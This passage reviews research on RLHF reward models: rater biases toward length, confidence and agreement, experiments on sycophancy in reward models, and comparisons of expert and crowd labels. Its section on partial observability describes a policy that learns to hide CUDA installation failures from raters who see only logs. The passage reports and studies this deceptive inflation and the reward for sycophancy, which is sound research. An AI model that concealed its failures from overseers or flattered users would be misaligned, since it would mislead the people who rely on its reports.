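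A reward model might also judge unfamiliar kinds of answers as a rater would. Testing this requires kinds of answers that were missing from the training data and that mislead people in new ways, with new choices from similar raters and a gold label for each pair. If the model only rewards confident agreement on a new topic, a fixed bonus for such agreement would explain the result. Predicting mistakes that depend on an unfamiliar trick would show that it has learned something more general about raters. Its preferences may instead match the gold labels, or neither the labels nor the raters' choices.

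Yudkowsky's conclusion about new cases depends on the reward model extrapolating as a rater would. Experiments showing that reward models agree with raters' familiar errors support only the earlier steps of his argument. A reward model with broad enough shortcuts could extrapolate like a rater without containing anything researchers would recognise as a model of a person.

### When raters see only part of what happened

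Some mistakes happen because raters cannot see everything that matters. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned instead to move between the ball and the camera, so raters thought it had succeeded. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this kind of problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

In their model, each possible course of events s has a return G(s), which is the total reward by the rater's own values. The rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and has a belief B(s | o) about how likely each course of events is, given that observation. The rater values the observation at the expected return under this belief:

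V(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s), summed over every course of events s

When the rater compares two observations, the difference in V determines the log odds of the choice, much as in the Bradley–Terry model. Standard RLHF treats the choice as if the rater had seen the events themselves. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a fixed observation for each course of events, the reward model learns the rater's expectation V, up to a constant, instead of G.

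The rater in this model has the right values and is never careless, so the learned return is wrong only because the rater's beliefs can be wrong. The reward model doesn't need to represent the rater internally, since a function from logs to scores is enough to reproduce V.

Their main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA normally, or try with a setting that hides error messages. The rater sees only the log. If CUDA is missing from the log, either the agent stopped or it tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose the rater thinks these are equally likely and considers a hidden failure worse than a visible one by 1. The returns are then:

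| What happened after the driver installation | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

Hidden failures and stopping look identical, so both get the average of −5 and 1. If the installation succeeds half the time, the true average return is 3.5 for trying openly and 3 for hiding errors. The learned average return is still 3.5 for trying openly but 4.5 for hiding errors, so a policy that maximises the learned return will hide errors.

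The rater must be very suspicious to prevent this, unless the penalty for hiding is large. Let h be the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure when the log is silent, and r the extra penalty for hiding. The silent log has an expected return of 1 − h(5 + r), and a visible failure has a return of −4, so hiding a failure gives the higher return when h is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1 the threshold is 83%, so a rater who is 80% sure that the agent hid a failure still prefers the silent log. With r = 20, suspicion above 20% is enough to make the rater prefer the visible failure.

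A rater's suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that silence about CUDA in the log means a hidden failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1, but the rater values the resulting log at −4.4. Trying openly has an average return of −2.5, which is higher than −4.4, so the policy makes an attempt that will probably fail, only because an open attempt avoids the suspicion of a hidden failure.

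Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better partly because raters overestimate it more. The definition does not require intent to deceive. They call the second overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value so that raters underestimate it less. They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever the learned return and the true return are highest for different policies. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises the apparent return and lowers the true one, which widens the gap between them. That gap equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so either overestimation has risen or underestimation has fallen. They extend the result to direct preference optimization.

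They checked the CUDA example by training a small reward model on a simulated rater's choices, and the policy changed its behaviour where the formula predicted. The result confirms the calculations, but the test involved no human raters or language models, so it can't show how often real raters hold beliefs that lead them to reward hiding.

A developer who knows the rater's beliefs could model them to remove some of the rater's mistakes from the reward. The developer searches for returns G that predict the rater's choices when averaged under those beliefs. The beliefs then explain the mistakes, so G no longer has to include them. This explicit model of the rater's errors differs from the predictor Yudkowsky was worried about, which leaves the errors in the reward.

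Accounting for the rater's beliefs may not fix the problem, even when those beliefs are known exactly. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the setting that hides errors, so the rater's choices determine only an average of the returns for those two cases. A reward model could give a huge reward for success with the setting on and a low one for success with it off, and still predict every choice correctly. In the simulation with even odds of success, the policy still hid its failures when the reward model took the rater's beliefs into account.

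The method worked in the other three settings Lang and colleagues tested, and standard RLHF had chosen a worse policy in all three. In one, stopping was best, and they attribute the success to luck because the rater's choices still left the returns ambiguous. The other two involved installing a different package, NumPy, where success is silent by default. Standard RLHF skipped the installation when the rater was trusting and produced a long, unwanted log when the rater was suspicious. With the new method, the rater's choices and known beliefs were enough to determine the returns in both settings, and the policy installed NumPy quietly.

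When the returns are fully determined, Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs lead to only small mistakes in the inferred returns. Learning those beliefs is harder, because they differ between people and nobody holds a probability for every possible state of a complex system. The researchers suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features that matter to them. Developers could also combine many cheap labels based on partial views with a few expensive ones based on full information, or let raters question the policy about what they cannot see.

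A false belief about physics fits the same scheme if the hidden state includes whether glass flows. Modelling the raters' confidence in the myth could then explain why they chose answer B. But the corrected reward takes the true state as input, so it could score A above B only if it were also given the fact that glass does not flow.

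## Rater habits found in preference data and in reward models

A reward model that predicts rater approval should reproduce its raters' habits at about the same strength. Testing this for a habit such as favouring long answers requires measuring, on the same pairs of answers, how often raters choose the longer one and how often the reward model scores it higher. Few studies measure both, so much of the evidence covers only raters or only reward models.

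### Confidence and missed errors

Some of these habits are familiar from psychology. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu et al., 2024) reviews research showing that people tend to believe statements that are easy to read. A good overall impression also raises people's ratings of separate qualities such as accuracy, a bias called the halo effect. Individual ratings are unstable too. In one study cited in the review, 65% of users changed a rating when asked for it again shortly afterward. This instability may be random error, but a shared tendency to believe fluent text is systematic.

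In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The instructions, which raters could not see, included one to use a cautious, uncertain tone and another to use an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowd raters marked the errors they found, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true rates.

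The raters missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be false. The researchers did their own checking knowing what they were testing for, and they admit that their labels are not strictly unbiased. They also left out refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers to 24% under the cautious instruction.

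In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues had some raters mark errors of ten types and others score the same answers for overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the overall score most, and factual errors and misreadings of the request lowered it much less. The experiment also included answers written for a different prompt, which raters correctly marked as irrelevant. Apparently because of the halo effect, raters also marked these answers as less factual, although their instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request.

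Scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. The researchers could not tell whether raters liked answers for being assertive or saw good answers as more assertive.

### Length, formatting and refusals

Researchers can use the PRISM dataset to compare what people say they want with what they reward. In late 2023, participants said how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as being factual, safe or helpful. They then put questions to several models at once and rated each answer from 1 to 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people, using twelve features computed from each answer's text. Seven were proxies for the qualities in the survey, and the survey didn't mention the other five, which included length, formatting and refusal language.

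Length had the strongest association with ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer received 5.6 more points, after accounting for the other features and for which model wrote it. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.7 more points, lists and headings with 1.9 more, and refusal language with 2.1 fewer. Phrases urging caution had almost no association with ratings, though people had rated safety as important. The five features missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven proxies did.

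None of the twelve features measures whether an answer is true, so the results do not establish that people claim to value accuracy and then reward length. The proxy for factual content, a count of numbers and capitalised words, had almost no relation to how factual participants thought an answer was. Length predicted that impression better. Participants may have used length as a sign of how informative an answer was, or they may have noticed real information that the proxy misses. The median answer was only 57 words long, so a longer one often had room to say more.

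Stated priorities did predict ratings when Chen and colleagues measured the qualities differently. People who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong in it. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations also gave less weight to length. The survey answers therefore had some predictive value, but they were little help in identifying which features of a text would lead to a high rating.

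Raters prefer longer answers more strongly in some datasets than in others. In the preference data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in Anthropic's data on helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and used the features to predict raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

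This analysis could not separate agreeing with a user who is right, which is no fault, from agreeing with one who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in three datasets. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. On a test set, the model matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. The table shows how often the chosen answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

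| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Raters' preference for agreement was weak overall, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The clear exception is Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own questions. Its voters strongly favoured answers that endorsed their mistaken claims about morals and relationships. Anthropic's raters were paid to play the part of a user, and Community Alignment used raters in five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that such differences in the task change what raters reward. People may well forgive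 flattery more readily when it is about themselves.

A reward model can learn to favor agreement for its own sake, even from a dataset in which most of the agreement is deserved. If users are usually right, the model can lower its loss by scoring agreement highly without checking the claim.

### The raters' state of mind

Fatigue, stress or hours of reading disturbing material may also affect a rater's judgment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that such states could shift labels in a consistent direction. In their model, each state has its own Bradley–Terry scores, and the reward model learns from the average of the choices made in all states.

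Suppose raters choose a soothing answer over a plain one 50% of the time when rested and 80% of the time when strained. If strained raters supply 30% of the labels, the soothing answer wins 59% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it 0.36 higher. Collecting more labels would not remove this error, because it is systematic. If different states pushed raters in opposite directions, their effects could cancel. Strain shared by many raters would also make their labels less independent, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

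All of this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer definitions, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no measurements of raters or labels, and some of the predictions can't be tested without data that only AI companies hold. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and that there is less about people who compare answers. The effect may be negligible, but preference datasets rarely record how long a rater had been working or what they had just read, so existing data can hardly settle the question.

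### How reward models score agreement

Besides the preference data, Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. They gathered 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

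Crowd raters who compared agreeable answers with explained corrections also tended to choose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held the misconceptions, so flattery can hardly explain their mistakes. They had no internet access and probably could not always tell which answer was true.

The 95% figure has no such human comparison, because raters did not see the bare corrections. It may partly reflect a preference for detailed answers over short contradictions. The agreeable answers were also unusually likely to score well, since the researchers had used a related reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. A misconception counted as "hard" in this experiment if Claude 2 itself gave it a high probability of being true. The reward model may therefore have failed on those cases because it also treated the misconception as true,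 rather than because it rewarded agreement.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed much of that uncertainty in tests of five public reward models, four of them near the top of current rankings. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a user suggestion and recorded how often the reward model favoured the suggested answer.

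| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

The newer models do better than the old one, but a wrong suggestion still overturned a correct ranking from about a quarter to more than half of the time. The three Skywork models went through the same training pipeline but have different base models, so the labels alone cannot explain the differences in their results. Fein and colleagues did not test human raters on the same questions, so it is unclear whether wrong suggestions change these models' rankings more readily than people's.

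A reward model can favor sycophancy even when its labels don't come directly from human raters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to choices made by Gemma, a Google language model. Gemma chose between answers by following a written constitution that discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted model still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Gemma may have learned this preference from text written by people or from earlier human feedback.

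### Changing one feature at a time

In ordinary preference data, long answers also tend to be more detailed and better organised, so it is hard to tell which feature led raters to choose them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate single features by having a language model rewrite an answer to increase one of them, such as length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. The model then rewrote the result without that feature, so that both versions would show any side effects of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models.

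Reward models scored answers with lists higher about as often as people preferred them, and their rankings differed from the human majority's on only 13% of those pairs. They scored answers with jargon and vague answers higher far more often than people preferred them, and their rankings differed from the majority's on more than half of those pairs.

It is less clear whether reward models learned sycophancy from raters. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time and the models chose it slightly less often, but the models disagreed with the majority on 41% of the pairs. If people split evenly, a model whose choices were unrelated to theirs would disagree on about 50%.

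These comparisons can also make a reward model look more biased than it is, because it can pick a feature more often than raters do without giving it more weight. In a sample of the models' training data, raters chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. A reward model that learned exactly this preference would score every structured answer 0.64 higher. If the two answers were otherwise equal, it would always rank the structured one first, while still predicting a 65.5% chance that a rater would choose it. A majority vote among three such raters would also favor the structured answer more often than a single rater does, about 73% of the time.

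On the rewritten pairs, people slightly disliked the features that a reward model favored. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's. Jargon may show how this happens. In the training sample, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, perhaps because it was often the more expert one. When the rewriting added jargon without expertise, people did not like it, but the reward models still rewarded it.

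When a reward model shares a bias with raters, as with lists, it has learned to predict their approval, including any undeserved approval. When its bias is much stronger than the raters' or points the other way, as with jargon and vagueness, it has learned a shortcut that predicts choices in the training data but reflects neither the raters' psychology nor the quality of the answers. However, the people in the test had not labelled the training data, so some of the gap between their bias and the model's could arise because the two groups of people differ.

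Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward models on new pairs in which an answer with one of these features loses to a good answer without it. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, and their scores on a general benchmark changed little. The models had evidently learned from the original labels to associate these features with quality, and extra examples could partly correct this. For lists and sycophancy, where the models had not been more biased than people, the same fine-tuning slightly increased disagreement.

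To look for style shortcuts in natural data, *BiasReducer* (2026) collects 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which the voter rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted. A reward model that often scores the longer answer higher on these pairs probably relies on style more than the voters did. Even an ideal predictor would get some of these pairs wrong, because selecting votes that went against a common preference also selects some careless votes.

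### Where a reward model disagrees with its own training labels

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a small public reward model with the raters' choices in Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 pairs, before and after training the model on those choices. The paper treated the raters' choices as correct. Training raised the model's agreement with the raters from 57% to 74%, so it still scored the rejected answer higher on 26% of pairs.

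A 26% disagreement rate is unsurprising for such noisy labels. Sharma and colleagues used their 23 features to predict held-out choices in the helpfulness part of this dataset and were right 71% of the time. They cite a 52-billion-parameter reward model that reached about 72%. Whether the disagreements follow a pattern is more informative than how often they occur.

Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each answer as helpful or not and harmless or not. It gave both answers the same labels in 73% of pairs, which suggests that many of the raters' choices were close calls. In the other pairs, its labels matched the raters' choices 86% of the time when the reward model had also matched them both before and after training, but only 34% of the time when the reward model had differed from them both times. The reward model also differed from the raters more often when the rejected answer had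 good features, such as eloquence or harmlessness, or the chosen one had bad features.

One explanation is that the reward model had learned what most raters valued, so its scores went against labels that did not fit that pattern. It would then be tracking quality on those pairs, even though it learned only from choices. But GPT-4 Turbo's judgment does not establish which response is better, because language models can share preferences that people lack. In experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three newer language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than people did.

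The training also changed the effect of harmless text on the reward from a loss of 0.85 points to a gain of 2.09, and it cut the bonus for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Here the raters' choices weakened a reward for style that the model had from earlier training. The model was still somewhat sensitive to tone. When the researchers reworded a sample of the answers without changing their meaning, the model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new disagreement were 13% higher if the rewording made the chosen answer sound less positive.

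### Length and hedging in current reward models

Older reward models often gave long answers high scores whatever their content. Developers have since curated training data to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists the number of paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks as other features that reward models may exploit.

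Fein and colleagues showed the effect of length with school mathematics problems, where an answer can grow longer without becoming more or less correct. They compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, and then with the same correct answer padded to about 477 words. The older DeBERTa model did no better than chance when both answers were short, but strongly favoured the padded answers. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to score the wrong answer higher when the correct one was padded.

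This is the opposite of the habit that Chen and colleagues found in raters, although the two results concern very different lengths. People who prefer 80 words to 50 may still dislike 477 words where 171 would do. Still, the reversal shows that how a reward model scores length can depend heavily on how developers choose and filter the labels.

Fein and colleagues tested how five reward models score hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. All five tended to score a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, which rewards false confidence. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The crowd raters in the assertiveness experiment also thought less of cautious answers, so the models' bias runs in the same direction as theirs. Ouyang and colleagues had suspected the opposite bias in InstructGPT, whose raters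 were told to reward humility.

Some of the biases Fein and colleagues found are harder to trace to raters. Scores depended on where the correct option appeared in a list. They also correlated weakly with how closely the wording resembled that of particular language models, at about 0.1 on average and between 0.2 and 0.4 in magnitude for some models. Raters might favour one model's style without noticing, but the reward model could also have learned the style of whichever model happened to write the winning answers.

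### Whether length and confidence are fair signs of quality

A preference for long or confident answers is sometimes justified, because a long answer often covers more, and people who know a subject usually sound surer than people who are guessing. Suppose the longer of two answers is better 60% of the time. A reward model that cannot judge the content at all should then score the longer answer 0.41 higher. This bonus should shrink as the model gets better at judging content. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a feature as spurious if, once the other features are known, it adds no information about true quality among the answers under study.

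The ratings in PRISM partly support this defence. Length raised ratings more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, and a good answer often has more to cover in those cases. The evidence on confidence is mixed. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, answers with a cautious tone contained fewer factual errors, so raters who distrusted that tone were misled. But by the researchers' own labels, answers in more complex language also contained fewer errors, so raters who took complexity as a good sign had some reason to.

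Reward models differ in how well they use stated confidence. Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers, and checked whether a reward model favoured higher confidence on the questions where it had scored the correct answer highest. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing the internal signals for stated confidence lowered it to 0.13, so the model's preference for confidence had carried useful information. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the same removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, which suggests that much of its preference for confidence had been a shortcut.

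Agreement with the user is harder to separate from quality. No adjustment of this kind reduced the models' support for wrong suggestions without reducing their support for right ones or causing other losses. Users are often right, so it is reasonable for a reward model to count their opinions as evidence. This justification is weaker in the tests with wrong suggestions, because the reward model had ranked the correct answer first before the user's opinion was added.

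These features carry some information, so penalising one of them can do harm. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with a length penalty subtracted from its reward, the policy's answers became shorter as intended, but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

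## Whether reward models agree more with experts or with crowd raters

When a reward model and crowd raters favor the same trait in answers, that trait may still be a fair sign of quality, so the shared preference does not show whether the model has learned to predict approval or to track quality. Pairs labelled by both experts and crowd raters allow a more direct comparison. Where the two groups choose different answers, a model that predicts approval should usually agree with the crowd raters it was trained on, while one that tracks quality should usually agree with the experts, provided that the experts are right more often.

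### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose one answer in every pair is better. Experts pick it 90% of the time, crowd raters pick it 75% of the time, and a reward model scores it higher 80% of the time, all with independent errors. The reward model and an expert agree on 74% of pairs, the sum of 72% where both are right (0.8 × 0.9) and 2% where both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1). The same calculation gives 65% agreement between the reward model and a crowd rater. An expert and a crowd rater disagree on 30% of pairs. In those pairs, the expert is right 75% of the time, and the reward model agrees with the expert 65% of the time.

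If m, e and c are the accuracies of the model, the experts and the crowd, the model's agreement with experts exceeds its agreement with the crowd by

(2m − 1) × (e − c)

In the example, the difference is 0.6 × 0.15, or 9 percentage points. If the errors are independent, any model that is right more than half the time agrees more with the more accurate group.

A hypothetical reward model has learned only to predict the crowd, and it matches the crowd's choices 80% of the time, whether or not experts agree with them. If experts and the crowd agree on 70% of pairs, the model matches the experts on 62% of all pairs, but on only 20% of the pairs where the two groups differ.

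| Reward model | Experts' accuracy | Agrees with experts | Agrees with crowd | Sides with experts where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, independent errors | 90% | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Matches the crowd 80% of the time | 90% | 62% | 80% | 20% |
| Right 80% of the time, independent errors | 70% | 62% | 65% | 46% |

A reward model can also agree slightly more with the crowd than with experts without sharing any of the crowd's errors, if the expert labels are less accurate than the crowd's. Expert labels could be less accurate if experts hurry, or if they judge answers by standards that other experts do not hold. Closer agreement with the crowd therefore suggests shared errors only if the expert labels are at least as accurate as the crowd's.

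A reward model can agree more with experts than with the crowd and still share some of the crowd's errors. In the first example, a quarter of the reward model's mistakes fall on pairs that the crowd also gets wrong, which is what chance would produce. If the overlap grew to 40%, the model would have picked up a good part of the crowd's errors and would still agree more with the experts. It would agree equally with both only if the overlap reached about 48%.

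A fair comparison requires experts and crowd raters to label the same pairs, because reward models' agreement with people varies so much between datasets. *DualEval* (2026) reports how often two reward models predicted people's choices on arena prompts, the kind of question users put to two chatbots at once. A public model predicted the choice on 57% of coding pairs and 71% of mathematics pairs, and a proprietary one on 74% and 88%. If crowd raters had labelled the coding pairs and experts the mathematics pairs, both models would have seemed to agree with experts more often, by 14 percentage points.

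### Experts and crowd raters on the same pairs

MultiPref, one of the datasets used in the experiments on disputed pairs, is suited to comparing experts with crowd raters. Kaufmann and colleagues describe each of its 10,461 pairs as having four labels, two from crowd raters and two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The dataset's official label is the majority choice, which combines the two groups' labels.

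*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), an August preprint by a single independent researcher, separated experts from crowd raters. Jha first had to decide what counts as a group's choice, because the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Many of these disagreements may be mild, with one expert calling a tie and the other preferring a response. About 26% of MultiPref labels are ties, and if experts called ties independently at that rate, exactly one of the two would do so on 39% of pairs.

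Jha's main analysis avoids a tie-breaking rule by including only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd raters agreed with each other. The experts and crowd raters gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of all 2,885 pairs (about 265), and in the remaining disagreements one group preferred an answer while the other saw a tie.

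Jha calls 9.2% a lower bound, since raters agree more easily on easy pairs. But the rate for the whole dataset depends on how one counts a split pool. If a split counts as a tie, the pools pick opposite winners on only 2.5% of all pairs, because only the same 265 or so reversals remain. If a split counts as a win for the first answer, the figure is 29.8%. The pools differed about equally often whether the models that wrote the two answers were close in quality or far apart.

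These differences mostly cancelled out in the averages. MultiPref's answers come from six models, and the expert and crowd labels ranked those models in the same order. Jha warns that this agreement is partly luck. Resampling the pairs changed the position of at least one model 28% of the time, and Jha estimates that a ranking of ten models would change 86% of the time. A reward model trains on individual pairs, so the differences would still affect it even if the averages were stable.

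The disagreement between experts and crowd raters may not be due to expertise. Jha made a similar comparison on MT-Bench, an older set of chatbot answers, between two groups with relevant knowledge, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts. They chose opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 comparable items, almost the same rate as experts and crowd raters in MultiPref.

### Which pool the judges followed

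Jha then tested three language models as judges, rather than trained reward models. Each judge rated 2,500 MultiPref pairs, once in each order, on the five-point scale the raters had used. The agreement figures below cover the pairs on which a judge gave a consistent verdict in both orders. Agreement can fall below 50% because a label can favor either answer or be a tie.

| Judge | Agrees with experts | Agrees with crowd | Lean to crowd, in points (95% interval) | Reverses when the order changes |
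|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 (3.4 to 10.3) | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 (2.2 to 8.2) | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 (0.8 to 6.7) | 23.7% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. When the two groups labeled a pair differently and a judge agreed with one of them, it agreed with the crowd between 54% and 58% of the time. The quality-tracking model in the first example would agree with the crowd on only 35% of such pairs.

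The lean is small and depends on the analysis. Jha's main analysis, chosen in advance, uses every pair and combines the two orders. It gives smaller gaps of 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the intervals touch zero. An earlier run of the second judge on half as many pairs also showed no clear effect. Some details of the setup mattered more than the choice of raters. When Jha changed only a judge's answer format, the judge gave the same verdict on just 47% of pairs.

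Jha first attributed the lean to noise in the expert labels, as in the last row of the table of examples. If that were the cause, less noisy judges should lean further. For example, if the experts are right 70% of the time and the crowd 75%, the formula gives a lean of 3 points for a judge that is right 80% of the time and 4.5 points for one that is right 95% of the time. Jha used the rate of reversals as a sign of how noisy each judge was, found that the less noisy judges leaned less, and withdrew the explanation.

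The evidence against noise as an explanation is weak. It rests on three judges whose intervals overlap. The trend disappears in the analysis that includes every pair, because the second judge has the largest gap there. Reversals also measure only sensitivity to order, which is one kind of error.

Jha's figures allow a rough check on whether the experts were much noisier than the crowd. The experts were unanimous on 49.9% of pairs, and both pools were unanimous on 27.6%, so the crowd raters were unanimous on about 55% of the pairs where the experts were. The crowd's rate across all pairs is probably a little lower, since pairs that are easy for one pool tend to be easy for the other, which would put it close to the experts' rate. But raters who agree aren't necessarily accurate, because crowd raters who believe the same myth also agree.

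Jha's alternative explanation, an untested guess, is that companies mostly buy preference labels from crowd raters, so judges trained on those labels learned the crowd's preferences. Testing this would require knowing where the judges' training data came from.

These results may not carry over to reward models. Jha conjectures that reward models will inherit the differences between pools. A standard reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot affect its scores. But a reward model trained on crowd labels learns the crowd's choices directly, so it could have a stronger lean than any of the judges had.

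The 265 pairs with opposite winners would make a good test set for a reward model. If raters had the accuracies in the first example and made errors independently, two experts who agreed with each other but disagreed with two crowd raters would be right 90% of the time. The quality-tracking model would side with the experts on 74% of such pairs. With 265 pairs, the standard error is about 3 points, small enough to distinguish 74% from an even split. Using only pairs with clear winners also avoids a problem with ties. Zhang and colleagues found that on MultiPref pairs that most raters had called a tie, a large public reward model still gave its favoured answer a 76% chance of winning on average.

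### Early evidence from trained reward models

In older work on summarization, Stiennon and colleagues measured how often their reward models agreed with the researchers and with the hired raters on summaries from one small model. The researchers counted as the experts because they had defined a good summary as one they themselves judged to be good.

The larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with researchers 78.0% of the time and with individual raters 70.8% of the time. The smaller model agreed with researchers 72.2% of the time and with individual raters 65.8% of the time. Both models agreed more with researchers than with the kind of rater whose choices they were trained on. The standard errors are about 4 points for researchers and 2 for raters, so neither gap is conclusive.

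Averaging can explain most of this, because a reward model fitted to thousands of noisy labels can be more accurate than the people who gave them. Raters agreed with researchers 77.7% of the time but with each other only 68.6% of the time, which suggests that individual raters made many random errors. If all errors are independent, the larger model's 70.8% agreement with raters implies about 81% agreement with researchers, close to the 78.0% observed.

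But the same assumptions also imply that researchers would agree with one another 91% of the time, whereas they agreed only 73% of the time on summaries of this kind. Each measured rate covers only the comparisons both parties labelled, so some rates may be based on harder pairs than others. This could also explain part of the 7-point gap between researchers and raters.

The majority choice of several raters contains less random error than a single rater's choice, but it keeps the errors that most raters share. A reward model that had mainly learned those shared errors should therefore match majorities especially well. The larger reward model agreed with majorities 72.5% of the time, no more than it agreed with researchers. Majorities agreed with researchers 84.4% of the time.

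However, the raters may have shared few mistakes for the reward model to learn. Stiennon and colleagues supervised their raters closely and dismissed the weakest, which removed much of the systematic difference between crowd and expert judgments that the comparison is meant to detect. Raters judging a summary of a Reddit post can also read the whole post, whereas raters judging an explanation of window glass have to know the physics already.

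The InstructGPT test on held-out raters could not have revealed mistakes that all the raters shared. The raters came from one pool of contractors, so a mistake common to the pool would have raised the reward model's accuracy on the held-out group as well.

### Scientists as raters

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, tested newer reward models against scientists who rated hypotheses about their own research questions. They had language models propose hypotheses based on the question and background of a recent preprint, then asked the preprint's author to rate them for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They turned the ratings from 6,749 scientists into preference pairs and held back 5,000 pairs for testing.

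The three top reward models from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, did little better than chance at predicting the scientists' preferences. The best of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, agreed with the scientists on 49% of pairs for novelty, 53% for feasibility and 55% for probability.

Bao and colleagues then trained their own reward model on the scientists' ratings, starting from a language model with 14 billion parameters. They used a Bradley–Terry loss that requires a larger score gap when the ratings are further apart. On biology pairs, the model reached 69% for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The version for social science reached 64%, 62% and 67%. The scientists' labels therefore taught the model some of what guided their ratings, which the general reward models had not learned from their own training labels.

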